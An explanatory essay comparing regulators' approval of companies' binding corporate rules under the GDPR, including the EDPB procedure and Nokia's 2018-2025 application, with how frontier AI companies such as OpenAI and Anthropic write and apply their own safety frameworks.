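# Regulator approval of company-written rules as a model for frontier AI safety frameworks

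## What binding corporate rules and AI safety frameworks are

Binding corporate rules (BCRs) and AI safety frameworks are both rules that companies write for themselves. BCRs cover data protection. Once a European regulator approves a corporate group's BCRs, the group may send personal data to its own companies outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the European Union plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. A safety framework is a document in which an AI company says which dangerous capabilities it tests for in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and what it will do when a model reaches them. In most places, no authority has to approve a safety framework before the company starts using it.

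The case for letting companies write their own rules is much the same in both fields. A company knows its own operations better than the state does. A multinational bank knows which of its computers hold customer records and which staff can open them. An AI developer knows what its unreleased model can do, or at least has the best means of finding out. A regulator drafting detailed rules from outside may get them wrong. *From Principles to Rules*, a paper on regulating frontier AI, says that specific rules give more certainty and are easier to enforce, but can quickly become outdated and lead to box-ticking. Broad principles suit a regulator who is unsure what behaviour would best serve the goal, but they give less certainty and cost more to enforce.

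Company-written rules look like a way to have specific rules without asking the regulator to draft them. The obvious worry is that a company has reasons to go easy on itself, so a lot hangs on who checks what it wrote. For BCRs the answer is a public authority. The German lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Binding Corporate Rules (BCR)*, a practitioner's guide, describes the result as "regulated self-regulation": the group develops rules to suit its own needs, and the authority decides whether they count as a legal safeguard. (John Braithwaite's more general term for this kind of system is enforced self-regulation.)

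### Personal data and the limits on sending it abroad

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the European Union's main law on personal data. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A name, an identification number, location data or an online identifier can be enough to identify someone. "Processing" covers almost anything one can do with the data, from collecting it to erasing it. The law applies to organisations established in the EU, wherever they do the processing. It also applies to organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Each member state has an independent data protection authority, which the GDPR calls a "supervisory authority", to enforce the law.

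A company could avoid the GDPR's requirements fairly easily if it were free to move its records to a country with weak rules and process them there. The GDPR therefore restricts transfers to "third countries", meaning countries outside the EEA, and the restriction still applies if the recipient passes the data on to another country. The three main lawful ways to send data abroad differ in who writes the terms.

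One way to allow transfers of personal data out of the EU is an adequacy decision. The European Commission, the EU's executive, examines a country's legal system, including its courts, its data protection regulator and how far its police and security services can access data. If the Commission finds the protection adequate, companies may send data there without further permission. It must review the decision at least every four years and can withdraw it.

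Without an adequacy decision, the company must provide its own safeguards. Many companies use standard contractual clauses, a contract whose text the Commission has adopted in advance. The sender and the recipient sign it, and no authority needs to approve the individual contract.

BCRs are also a safeguard of this kind, but the company writes the text. They work only inside a corporate group, or among enterprises engaged in a joint economic activity, so a company cannot use them to send data to an unrelated supplier. The rules have to bind every member concerned, including employees, and give enforceable rights to the people whose data the group moves. According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s *Recommendations 1/2022 on the Application for Approval* (2023), applicants have to spell out the GDPR's requirements in the rules themselves, not just promise to obey them, and the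 result should be a level of protection "essentially equivalent" to the GDPR's. The EDPB, an EU body made up of the national authorities, gives an opinion on every draft approval before one of those authorities, the lead authority, takes the decision. The European Commission's *What are binding corporate rules?* outlines this procedure.

(If none of these routes is open, a company can fall back on a list of exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent to the transfer. The exceptions are for specific situations, and a group that moves staff and customer records between continents every day could hardly build on them.)

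Adopting BCRs takes more work than signing the Commission's clauses, but one attraction, according to Helbing, is the chance to establish a single data protection culture across a global business. The EDPB allows groups to use their BCRs as a worldwide policy, covering offices inside and outside Europe. However, the approval covers only transfers from companies under the GDPR to countries without an adequacy decision, and onward transfers to other group members bound by the rules.

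### Rules for controllers and rules for processors

BCRs come in two versions because the GDPR gives different duties to controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. For example, a supermarket that runs a loyalty scheme is the controller of its customers' records, and the cloud company that stores those records is a processor.

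Controller BCRs cover data that the group itself is responsible for, such as its personnel files. They apply when a controller in the group sends such data to another group company abroad, even if that company only processes the data on the sender's instructions. Processor BCRs cover data that a group handles for outside clients. The cloud company would need them to pass the supermarket's records from its Irish subsidiary to its Indian one. The Maltese regulator reported in IDPC's *EDPB contributes to the LED evaluation and adopts recommendations* (2026) that the EDPB adopted new recommendations in January 2026, clarifying that processor BCRs are for transfers between processors in a group when the controller is outside it. The public consultation on the European Data Protection Board's *Recommendations 1/2026 on the Application for Approval* (2026) closed on 2 March. Google's Irish company,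 Workday and the Business Software Alliance all sent comments, which gives some idea of who relies on processor BCRs.

The controller version is the closer match to an AI safety framework, because an AI company's framework governs models that the company itself decides to build, for its own purposes.

### What a safety framework contains

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the original design defined levels of capability and matched each to the protections that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic also committed to pause if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI published its own framework three months later. By June 2026 the practice was common enough that *Toward a Federal Framework*,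 a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, described an emerging consensus among lawmakers on requiring developers to have and publish such a document.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is an example of how an AI safety framework works. Under it, OpenAI tracks three areas in which a model could contribute to severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, equipped with tools and without human help, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets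 given only a general goal. If a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's framework sets a test, a threshold and a consequence for crossing it, and people inside the company handle all three. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

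In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said that it was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the 2025 wording on what Critical requires may not be final. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold, and that this called for stronger safeguards both during development and before release. OpenAI released the model two days later and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), had by then significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions.

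OpenAI may well have judged all of this correctly, but the same company set the threshold, measured the model against it and decided what followed, and it was redrafting the document in the same weeks. Anthropic also revises its rules often, and lists four versions that took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. Some laws now attach consequences to what companies write. According to the research organisation METR, California requires large developers to publish a framework, and the commitments in it are legally binding. But a duty to publish a framework is much weaker than a duty to get it approved.

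### Approving rules is different from approving models

When people call for AI companies to need government approval, they may mean either of two things. Rule approval is a regulator's acceptance of the rules that a company will follow. Model approval is a regulator's permission to train or release a particular model. People often use words like "licensing" for both, but most of the well-known proposals concern models. OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. In 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of its cybersecurity capabilities, the White House briefly explored government review before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of a process so that future models are "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme for early government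 access. Under each of these plans, the government would review a model, and the company could leave its framework unchanged.

When the lead authority approves BCRs, it confirms that the document meets the GDPR's requirements but does not check each transfer the group will make under it. To make sure applicants understand this, the European Data Protection Board's application form includes an acknowledgement that someone at board level must sign. Before sending any data, the exporting company must itself assess whether the destination country's laws or practices, such as those on government surveillance, would prevent the recipient from following the rules. If they would, the exporter must add its own protections, which the authorities do not assess as part of the approval. If no added protection would be sufficient, the transfer is unlawful even if the rules have been approved.

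Applied to AI, rule approval would have the regulator approve the framework and leave each release decision to the company. In the case of Astra, a regulator would have reviewed the definition of Critical, the tests behind it and the instruction to halt, presumably long before the model existed. It could have sent the framework back if the threshold was too high or the required response too vague. OpenAI would still have decided whether Astra had crossed the threshold and whether the new protections were good enough. Under model approval, the regulator would have had to make both of those decisions for every model.

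A company with excellent approved rules can still misjudge a model or fudge the result. Model approval addresses this directly, but it relies on test data from the applicant. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for approval regulation of frontier AI, concedes that a firm seeking approval might report its data fraudulently. Model approval also gives the regulator more work, since it must keep up with every release rather than review one framework per company and any amendments.

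Rule approval belongs to a broader group of proposals that focus on the company rather than the model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another Washington think tank, argued for regulating the large businesses that develop the most powerful models, on the grounds that American regulators already do this in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. A regulator could do this without approving a company's rules, so the Carnegie proposal supports the general approach but not the BCR version in particular.

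No published work appears to compare BCR approval with AI safety frameworks directly, so any comparison has to draw on separate literatures on data protection law and frontier AI. Conclusions from one may not apply to the other, for at least two reasons. A data protection authority checks a corporate group's rules against a long and detailed statute, whereas a regulator reviewing a safety framework would have much less to check it against. A single unchecked decision could also do far more harm in AI. An unlawful transfer of personnel files wrongs the people in them, but a bad model release could, on OpenAI's own definition of severe harm, kill thousands. Someone could therefore consistently think that approving a company's rules is enough for data protection but not nearly enough for AI.

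Disagreements about who should check AI companies' rules concern rigor, enforceability, delay and capture. People dispute whether a regulator's review makes the rules any stricter than the company would have made them alone, and whether approved rules are easier to enforce than rules the company has merely published. Delay matters because a framework that waits too long for approval may describe outdated models. Capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the interests of the companies it regulates, and people disagree about how likely it is when a handful of very rich companies also know far more about the technology than the officials reviewing them.

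## How data protection authorities review and approve a company's rules

European regulators worked out a procedure for approving BCRs well before the GDPR. The Article 29 Working Party, a committee of national data protection authorities that the EDPB later replaced, described BCRs in a working paper in 2003. In April 2005 it adopted a paper on how the authorities should cooperate when reviewing an application. They needed to cooperate because, under EU law at the time, each country gave its own permission to send data abroad, so a group with offices in ten countries could need ten authorities to accept the same document.

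Some authorities used to reduce the work through mutual recognition. Once one of them had examined a group's rules, the others accepted its examination. According to the French authority's guide *When and how to submit your BCRs project* (CNIL, 2025), mutual recognition ended when the GDPR made an EDPB opinion part of every approval.

Article 47 of the GDPR requires authorities to approve BCRs through the "consistency mechanism" in Article 63, which exists to make them all apply the law in the same way. Article 64 makes the EDPB's opinion part of that mechanism, so a private understanding among some of the authorities could not replace that opinion.

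Other authorities also have a practical reason to read the draft rules before approval. Under the GDPR, one authority's approval covers the whole EEA, and no other authority can require the group to get a separate permit. If the Finnish authority approves weak rules, the French authority has to accept them. In a sense, the GDPR kept mutual recognition for the final decision but abolished it for the review. Countries that wanted a single approval of an AI safety framework to count everywhere would also have to choose between trusting the first reviewer and each reading the document themselves.

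The Article 29 Working Party's *Working Document Setting Forth a Co-Operation Procedure* (2018) adapted the approval process to the GDPR. The EDPB (2025) replaced it on 13 March 2025 with a version that keeps the main stages but adds detail on how authorities exchange comments and settle disagreements. Under the new version, every authority has a say on controller BCRs, whereas the 2018 procedure included only the authorities of countries from which the group would send data.

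### The stages and their time limits

The GDPR has no specific rules for choosing a lead authority or for how the authorities should work together before the draft reaches the EDPB. The authorities wrote that part of the procedure themselves. Only the time limits for the EDPB's opinion and the lead authority's reply come from the GDPR.

| Stage | What happens | Time limit | If an authority stays silent |
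|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of lead | Other authorities may object to the proposed lead | Two weeks, plus two more if any authority asks | It consents |
| Lead review | The lead and the group work on the draft | None | Not applicable |
| Co-review | One or two other authorities comment | One month, longer if justified | It agrees |
| Cooperation | All authorities comment on a consolidated draft | One month | It agrees |
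| EDPB opinion | The EDPB gives its view of the lead's draft decision | Eight weeks from a complete file, plus six if the case is complex | It agrees |
| Reply to the opinion | If the EDPB wants changes, the lead says whether it will make them | Two weeks | Not applicable |
| Approval | The lead adopts its decision | None | Not applicable |

The group starts by proposing a lead authority and justifying the choice. The location of its European headquarters matters most. The authorities also consider which company in the group is responsible for data protection, which is best placed to handle the application and enforce the rules, where the group takes most decisions about the data, and which country most of the transfers will leave from. These are not formal criteria. The authority that receives the application can decide that another would be more suitable, and the authorities can reassign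 the application among themselves, for example because the chosen one has too much work. This limits a group's freedom to pick a sympathetic regulator, which would otherwise create a risk of regulatory capture. If the authority the group approached declines the role, it has to explain why, and the authorities try to agree on a lead within a month of first receiving the papers.

The lead authority then reviews the draft and advises the group on it. In France, the group sends an application form and waits a month for any objections to the CNIL acting as lead authority. It then submits its draft rules with a table that matches each requirement to the relevant article of the draft. The group keeps control of the text, often through a law firm, while CNIL staff ask questions and suggest changes. The CNIL is the group's only contact. It passes on and explains requests from the other authorities,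 but it also speaks up for the applicant when it thinks this is necessary.

When the lead is satisfied, it sends the draft to the co-reviewers. There are two co-reviewers if the group will transfer data from 14 or more member states, and one or two otherwise. The group revises the text in response to their comments and produces a consolidated draft, which the lead circulates to all the authorities through the EDPB's secretariat. An authority can stop the draft at this point only by giving a reasoned objection.

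The rule on silence prevents an understaffed authority from holding up everyone else's work. But an approval therefore does not show that all of the roughly thirty authorities read the rules, since some may have let the month pass without doing so, even if others studied every clause.

The time limits apply only to an authority's response to each draft. They do not limit the number of drafts or the time the company spends revising them, so an application can last for years without anyone missing a deadline.

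### Rounds of comments and BCR sessions

The authorities count their exchanges with the company in rounds. A round starts when the lead authority sends the company its draft with comments. The company revises the draft and sends it back, and the round ends when the authorities involved at that stage have checked whether the changes address their comments. If they don't, another round begins. Suppose an authority objects that a draft sets no deadline for answering complaints, and the company adds a deadline of six months, which the authority considers far too long. Objecting to the new deadline would start another round, but correcting a typo or explaining an earlier comment would not.

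The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) notes that the lead review and the co-review have no maximum number of rounds. Both continue until the reviewing authorities are satisfied. In the cooperation stage, where all the authorities comment, the EDPB expects any serious disagreement to be clear after the third round. The lead authority can then call a BCR session.

A BCR session is an informal meeting of staff from all the authorities and the EDPB's secretariat, without the company. The authorities try to agree on what they want from the company so that it doesn't receive conflicting demands. The lead authority can call a session at any stage of the procedure. Sessions are optional, but the EDPB highly recommends them to speed up approval, and it acknowledges that the time approval takes may deter some applicants.

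The authorities get at least 14 days' notice of a session, and the lead must send them the draft and a list of the disputed points at least ten working days beforehand. After the session, the lead circulates what the authorities agreed, ideally as exact wording that the company can put into its rules. The authorities then have five working days to object. If none objects, the lead sends the result to the company and the fourth round begins. A fifth can follow if anything is still unresolved.

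If the session ends without agreement, the dispute goes to the EDPB's expert subgroup on international transfers, which is also made up of staff from the authorities. The subgroup decides by majority vote. It can refer a question to the plenary, the full meeting of the EDPB's members, if the answer would substantially affect how authorities assess future BCRs. The plenary also takes disputes that the subgroup cannot resolve.

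These arrangements probably affect later applications too. The EDPB gives the possible effect on future BCRs as a reason for all authorities to attend the sessions, although formally the authorities assess each group's rules separately and their view of one set does not prejudice their view of the next. An authority that has agreed on wording for one company is unlikely to accept much weaker wording from another a few months later. Over time, the sessions should therefore produce shared expectations more detailed than the published requirements, though companies outside the process may find it hard to learn what those expectations are.

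### Why a non-binding opinion carries weight

Once the lead thinks the company can answer all the comments, it asks for a final draft and submits its own draft decision to the EDPB. The EDPB's secretariat prepares the opinion with two authorities, one that acted as co-reviewer and one that did not. The eight weeks start only when the EDPB's chair has declared the file complete. The EDPB adopts the opinion by a simple majority of its members, and the lead may not approve the rules while it waits for the opinion.

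The EDPB's opinion is not binding. If the EDPB endorses the draft decision, the lead authority approves the company's rules. If the EDPB wants changes, the lead authority can either have the company make them or announce that it is keeping its decision unchanged. It might be tempted to keep its decision if it were convinced the EDPB had made a mistake.

Article 65 discourages the lead authority from departing from the opinion. If it does, any other authority concerned, or the European Commission, can refer the matter back to the EDPB for a binding decision. The EDPB has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, and can extend this by another month. If it can't reach two-thirds, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority, so a majority large enough to adopt the opinion is eventually large enough to impose it. The lead cannot approve the rules while the EDPB is deciding.

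The procedure has a gap because referral is optional: the lead authority could ignore the opinion and go ahead if nobody made a referral. But a single dissatisfied authority could prevent this by referring the case, and if the lead authority were then overruled, it would only have delayed the company it was trying to help.

The authorities seem to settle their differences long before a vote. In January 2026 the EDPB adopted opinions on four sets of rules, from Heineken, AkzoNobel, FrieslandCampina and ABB, all with the Dutch authority as lead (EDPB, 2026). No member asked to discuss any of them, and the members approved all four in a single unanimous vote, together with an unrelated item about the oversight of auditors. The EDPB had handled BCR opinions the same way in May 2025 (EDPB, 2025) and again that July.

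I would expect much the same minutes if the earlier stages were working well, since the lead authority is supposed to hold a draft back until the company can answer every comment. So these votes don't necessarily mean that the EDPB approves every draft without real scrutiny.

 The published documents cannot settle the question, because the authorities publish the EDPB's opinion and the lead's decision but not the comments that led to them. (Anyone can ask for the underlying files under freedom of information laws, so a patient researcher might be able to find out.)

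### Nokia's application, 2018 to 2025

The telecoms company Nokia applied for approval of two sets of rules, one as a controller and one as a processor. The Finnish authority received both requests on 21 December 2018. It was the natural choice to lead the review because Nokia has its headquarters in Finland. Most of the detail on the controller rules comes from the Office of the Data Protection Ombudsman's *Data Protection Ombudsman's decision approving Controller Binding Corporate Rules for Nokia* (2025).

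The review followed the 2018 version of the procedure. Nokia planned to send data from 26 EEA countries, over the threshold of 14, and two other authorities acted as co-reviewers. The remaining authorities concerned then reviewed the rules. The decision does not give dates for these steps or mention what the authorities asked Nokia to change.

According to the EDPB's *Lausunto 4/2025* (2025), its opinion on Nokia's controller rules, the Finnish authority submitted its draft decision on 17 February 2025 and the file was complete on 4 March. The EDPB adopted the opinion on 8 April, five weeks into the eight it was allowed. It found that the rules contained everything the GDPR and its own recommendations required, and it had no open questions. The minutes of the EDPB's *104th Plenary meeting* (2025) show that, as in the Dutch cases, members voted unanimously and without discussion, approving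 both Nokia opinions along with two unrelated items.

The Finnish authority approved the controller rules six days later, on 14 April. The Office of the Data Protection Ombudsman's *Data Protection Ombudsman's decision approving Processor Binding Corporate Rules for Nokia* (2025) has the same date. Anu Talus signed the controller decision as Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman, and she had already signed the EDPB's opinion on it as the board's chair. The opinion was a collective decision of the members, and the chair has to come from some national authority, so this is less odd than it looks.

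The process took more than six years, but the formal EDPB stage and the final approval took only eight weeks of that. The rest went on earlier stages, which left the least public record. Inexperience may partly explain the length, since the Finnish authority had never approved a company's BCRs before.

The requirements also changed while Nokia was waiting. The exporter's duty to check the destination country's laws comes from *Schrems II*, a July 2020 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, and the EDPB's recommendations on controller BCRs followed in June 2023. The Finnish authority applied both to Nokia's application, which predated them. Companies with processor BCRs now face a similar adjustment. The EDPB adopted the final version of its processor recommendations on 11 November 2026. Applicants must bring their documents into line during the application, and groups with approved rules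 must do so in their annual update for 2028.

The approval decision gives a fair idea of what the reviewers looked for. It lists the 14 items that Article 47(2) requires BCRs to cover and the part of Nokia's rules that covers each. For example, Section 9 covers staff training and Section 10 covers audits. The decision contains no findings on whether Nokia's staff were already keeping to these commitments.

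In a press release about its approval, Nokia (2025) called BCRs the "gold standard of privacy compliance" and said that regulators had recognised its excellence in managing customer and employee data, and that all 27 European authorities had carried out a "rigorous review". The decision supports a more modest claim, that Nokia's rules meet the legal requirements and provide appropriate safeguards for transfers. An AI company with an approved safety framework would also be tempted to present approval of a document as approval of its conduct.

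The public can at least read the approved rules. The public version of Nokia's *Binding Corporate Rules for Data Controller* (2025) is 35 pages long, and the last dozen pages list the group companies that the rules bind.

Companies in varied industries have continued to apply. As of late November 2026, the most recent opinions in *Documents*, the EDPB's online register, include those on the tyre maker Michelin (with France as the lead), the data company Snowflake (the Netherlands) and the IT firm HCL Tech (Ireland).

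### The United Kingdom's single regulator

The UK kept BCRs when it left the EU, but it has only one data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Under the ICO's *Application for approval of UK binding corporate rules for data Controllers*, the Commissioner alone approves the rules, without co-reviewers, a consolidated draft for other countries to comment on or an EDPB opinion. Clarkslegal's *New guidance on UK Binding Corporate Rules* notes that new applicants have had to use the ICO's own forms and tables since 1 January 2021. The ICO later simplified the process and now asks for supporting documents and commitments only once, according to the law firm Wiggin.

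An AI regulator in a single country would look more like the ICO than the EDPB. Much of the European procedure exists because one approval has to satisfy about thirty countries, so its length and complexity are poor evidence of how much work it takes to review a company's rules. But a single regulator has no counterparts abroad to notice what it missed, and no procedure like Article 65 for correcting its decision if it is too lenient.

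Groups that already have EU approval can take a shorter route in the UK. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes a UK BCR Addendum* describes an addendum, final since 19 December 2023, that extends a group's approved EU rules to transfers from the UK, so the group doesn't have to write a second set. The group still has to apply to the ICO, but according to Mondaq's *UK binding corporate rules*, the ICO has strongly suggested that this route will be quicker and easier than a full application. The Mondaq article, which takes the applicant's perspective, adds that a long engagement with any regulator gives the regulator time to find more points to question.

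## What approved rules require, and how they are overseen and enforced

Besides binding the group and giving individuals enforceable rights, BCRs must cover the 14 items in Article 47 of the European Union's GDPR that the Finnish authority checked for Nokia. Some of these items are brief. For example, Article 47 requires "appropriate" training for staff who regularly handle personal data, but does not specify how often or on what topics. The European Data Protection Board fills such gaps in Recommendations 1/2022 with a table of more than thirty pages. For each requirement, the table specifies whether the applicant must write it into the rules, explain it in the application form, or do both. For instance, a group must state in its rules that employees must obey them, and explain in the form what makes that duty legally binding.

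Despite its name, the document leaves applicants little choice. The authorities that wrote it also vote on the opinion about each draft, and they expect groups with approved rules to follow it too. The Dutch lawyer Lokke Moerel (2011), in *Binding Corporate Rules*, her doctoral thesis, saw the same thing happening before the GDPR. The regulators' opinions were setting norms for companies in all but name, and she asked whether the regulators should therefore have to meet standards of transparency and redress, as a lawmaker would. She wanted the law to state general principles and the European Commission to add the detail. In the end Article 47 let the Commission specify only how companies and authorities exchange information about BCRs, so the detail stayed with the regulators. (They did at least hold a public consultation before adopting the final text.)

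### The main commitments

Individuals can enforce some of a group's commitments in court, but not others.

| Subject | What the group commits to | Can individuals enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection principles | Limits on why it uses data and how long it keeps them, with a complete list of its legal grounds for processing | Yes |
| Individual rights | Letting people see, correct, erase or object to the use of their data | Yes |
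| Complaints | A contact point and a reply within one month, or three for complex cases | Yes |
| Data breaches | Telling the authority within 72 hours where feasible, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | Yes, for the duty to tell them |
| Foreign laws | Checking whether they prevent compliance, and challenging unlawful government requests for data | Yes |
| Cooperation | Accepting inspections and obeying the authorities' decisions | Yes, where it relates to another enforceable commitment |
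| Training | Up-to-date courses at stated intervals | No |
| Audits | Checks at a stated frequency, covering every part of the rules | No |
| Compliance network | A data protection officer or equivalent, with top management's support | No |
| Changes to the rules | Recording changes and reporting them to the authorities | Only the duty to tell individuals about updates |

The group must develop its training programme and materials in some detail before approval, and the reviewers may ask to see examples. The courses must cover what staff should do when a government asks for data, probably the situation where an untrained employee could do the most damage.

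A group may use its own staff as auditors, but the rules must guarantee their independence, and the data protection officer should not audit if this could create a conflict of interest. Each audit doesn't have to cover all of the rules, as long as auditors examine every part at suitable intervals. The auditors report to the privacy officer, the board of the European company liable for breaches and, where appropriate, the parent company's board.

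The cooperation duty addresses a problem that any national regulator of a global company faces. Under the GDPR, an authority exercises its powers on its own country's territory, so the Finnish authority can't inspect an office in Chennai on its own authority. BCRs partly solve this by having the group itself commit to inspection. Every company bound by the rules, wherever it is, must accept audits and on-site inspections by the authorities. The group can't restrict inspections to business hours or withhold audit results as business secrets. If it disputes how an authority is supervising it, the courts of that authority's country decide. The commitment would be much less useful if the Indian government objected to an inspection, because a company's promise doesn't bind the state it operates in.

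### How a company policy acquires legal force

Companies' internal policies don't normally give outsiders any rights. If a bank has a policy of answering emails within two days and takes a week, its customers usually can't sue over it. To become BCRs, a policy needs a legal instrument that binds the group's companies to follow it and lets outsiders enforce the policy against them.

The most straightforward instrument is an intra-group agreement, a contract between the companies in the group. It makes the people whose data the group transfers "third-party beneficiaries", who can enforce parts of the contract without having signed it. The European Data Protection Board says the law in every member state allows this.

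One company can instead make a unilateral declaration that binds the others. The authorities accept a declaration only if the company taking on liability is in a member state whose law treats such declarations as binding. That company must also have the legal power to bind the rest of the group. The group must check for further formalities, such as a duty to publish the declaration.

This caution about declarations reflects a difficulty that Moerel analysed. She regarded BCRs as, in principle, unilateral undertakings by the multinational. Dutch law and the law of most other member states would enforce such an undertaking, but regulators had noted that it might not be binding in Italy and Spain. She proposed that EU law make BCRs enforceable as unilateral undertakings in every member state. The GDPR requires the rules to confer enforceable rights, but it leaves the group to find an instrument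 that achieves this under national law.

Binding employees is simpler. The group can put a clause in their contracts, sign a collective agreement or adopt an internal policy, each with sanctions for breaking the rules. Moerel found that companies usually relied on a clause requiring staff to follow all company codes "as amended from time to time", so they didn't have to renegotiate thousands of contracts whenever they changed a code.

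Moerel also considered whether a company's public promises could bind it without such an instrument. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers about how they handle personal data. In March 2011 the FTC announced a settlement with Google, which it had accused of breaking its privacy promises when it launched the social network Buzz. Google agreed to set up a comprehensive privacy programme, with regular independent audits for 20 years. Moerel argued that the FTC could also pursue a multinational that published BCRs for customer data and then ignored them. She was more doubtful about rules for employee data, since employees are not acting as consumers and companies usually publish these rules only on an intranet.

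European consumer law offered similar arguments, for example that breaking a published code is an unfair commercial practice. Publishing rules can therefore create some legal risk for a company even if no regulator has approved them. However, the traditional remedy was an injunction, which generally only consumer associations could seek, so an individual who had lost money might get nothing. BCRs give individuals a right to compensation and make a party within reach of a European court responsible for paying it.

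### Who pays for a breach abroad

Suppose a Finnish group sends its payroll records to its own office in Manila. The office handles them carelessly, and a criminal uses a Portuguese employee's bank details to steal from her. Without BCRs or a similar safeguard, she might have to sue a company in the Philippines under Philippine law.

Under BCRs, at least one group company in the EEA, here the Finnish parent, must accept liability for what members outside the EEA do. The employee can bring her claim in Portugal, where she lives, and has the same rights against the parent as if it had mishandled the records itself in Finland. She can also complain to the Portuguese data protection authority, and she doesn't have to use the company's own complaints process first. A non-profit organisation can represent her.

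She must show that she suffered damage and establish facts that make it likely that a breach of the rules caused it. The burden of proof then moves to the parent, which must show that the Manila office was not responsible or that no breach took place. This makes a large practical difference because only the company holds the access logs.

A right to compensation is worth little if the company can't pay. The parent must therefore confirm, when it applies for approval, that it has enough assets to pay or has made other arrangements to do so, and it must renew this confirmation every year. The group can decide how to divide the cost internally. Moerel expected the European headquarters to recover the money from the subsidiary at fault, usually under an agreement between the companies.

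The employee could not sue just because the Manila office had skipped its training or missed an audit, though she could presumably cite the missed audit as evidence of carelessness. She might not know what the audit programme was supposed to involve, because a group may leave such details out of the public version of its rules. But the group must give people the full text of the parts on data protection principles, liability and their own rights.

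Outside enforcement of a company's internal procedures therefore depends mostly on the authorities. This matters for AI because much of a safety framework consists of such procedures. OpenAI's promise to test a model and have its Safety Advisory Group review the results is more like a BCR audit programme than a customer's right to see her data. If OpenAI skipped the review, it would be hard to identify an individual with an obvious personal claim.

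### What approval gives the group, and what it leaves to the group

The main benefit of approval is that the group needs no further permission for its transfers. According to the EDPB's procedure, this remains true if the group later extends the rules to an office in another member state. By contrast, a company that writes its own contract clauses for a transfer, instead of using the Commission's standard ones, needs authorisation from an authority.

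Approval does not make every transfer under the rules lawful. The exporting company still needs a legal ground for using the data at all, and if the group company abroad only processes the data on its behalf, the two must also sign a detailed contract covering that work. The exporter can't send anything to a group company that isn't yet effectively bound by the rules and able to follow them. For example, a group that buys a business in Brazil can't rely on its BCRs to send personnel files there before the Brazilian staff have been trained.

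Judging foreign surveillance laws is probably the hardest task that approval leaves to the company. The 2023 Recommendations clearly make the exporter responsible for it under BCRs. An article in Global Compliance News (2020), published within weeks of the *Schrems II* judgment, had instead told companies that the authorities had to assess whether the safeguards in BCRs were adequate, whereas users of standard clauses had to make their own assessment and were accountable if they got it wrong. That would have been a considerable advantage for BCRs.

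The exporter must consider the circumstances of the transfer, such as the industry, the kind of data and where the recipient will store it, along with the laws that let the authorities there demand access. It may consider that the recipient has never received such a demand, but only if other objective evidence supports the same conclusion. It must document the assessment, show it to the data protection authorities if they ask, and monitor changes in the law.

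If the recipient can't follow the rules even with extra protections, the exporter must suspend the transfer and any others to which the same reasoning applies. If the problem isn't fixed within a month, the exporter must end the transfer, and the recipient must return or destroy the data it already has. A recipient that gets a government demand for data must review whether the demand is lawful, challenge it if there are reasonable grounds, and hand over no more than it has to.

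These duties require the group's own lawyers to decide whether, for example, American or Chinese surveillance goes beyond what is necessary in a democratic society. If they honestly conclude that it does, the group could lose a large part of its business.

### Oversight after approval

The authority that approves a group's rules is often not the one that checks whether the group follows them. The European Data Protection Board gives that job to the authority responsible for the company that exports the data. If a French subsidiary of Nokia sends customer records to India under rules the Finnish authority approved, the French authority assesses whether the Indian company follows them.

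This may make it easier for the French authority to criticise, since it has no approval of its own to defend. But it also divides knowledge between the authorities. The Finnish authority spent six years on Nokia's documents, while the French one may know the company's French operations better and the rules less well. The lead authority continues to receive updates about the rules and passes them on to the others.

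The group must report changes through the lead authority. If a change might reduce the protection or significantly affect the rules, such as moving liability to a different company, the group must notify the authorities in advance and explain its reasons. The authorities then decide whether the change needs a new approval. The group reports other changes once a year, along with any additions to its list of companies, and must send a notice even if nothing has changed.

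One weakness is that the group itself makes the initial judgment about how serious a change is. If it wrongly treats a change as harmless, it may operate under the weaker rule for up to a year before the authorities hear about it. The annual notice at least gives the authorities a fixed occasion to catch the mistake.

The annual update also lets the authorities raise their standards for rules they have already approved. All groups with controller BCRs had to adopt the new Recommendations in their 2024 update. The changes included much more detail on audits, wider rights for individuals and wording closer to the GDPR's, according to *Update Binding Corporate Rules Regulators Expand Requirements* by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. Because such changes are meant to improve protection, they generally don't require a new approval. Groups with processor BCRs will have to make a similar update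 in 2028. A group therefore has to keep its rules in line with the authorities' current standards after approval.

How closely the authorities watch the group between updates depends on their own initiative. The group only has to provide audit results "upon request", and an authority with a long queue of complaints about other companies might never ask for them.

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, an authority that suspects a problem can demand information, carry out its own audit and enter the company's premises in accordance with national procedure. If it finds an infringement, it can reprimand the company, order it to change its practices by a set date, ban the processing or suspend the flow of data to a recipient abroad. It can also impose a fine, which for unlawful transfers can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

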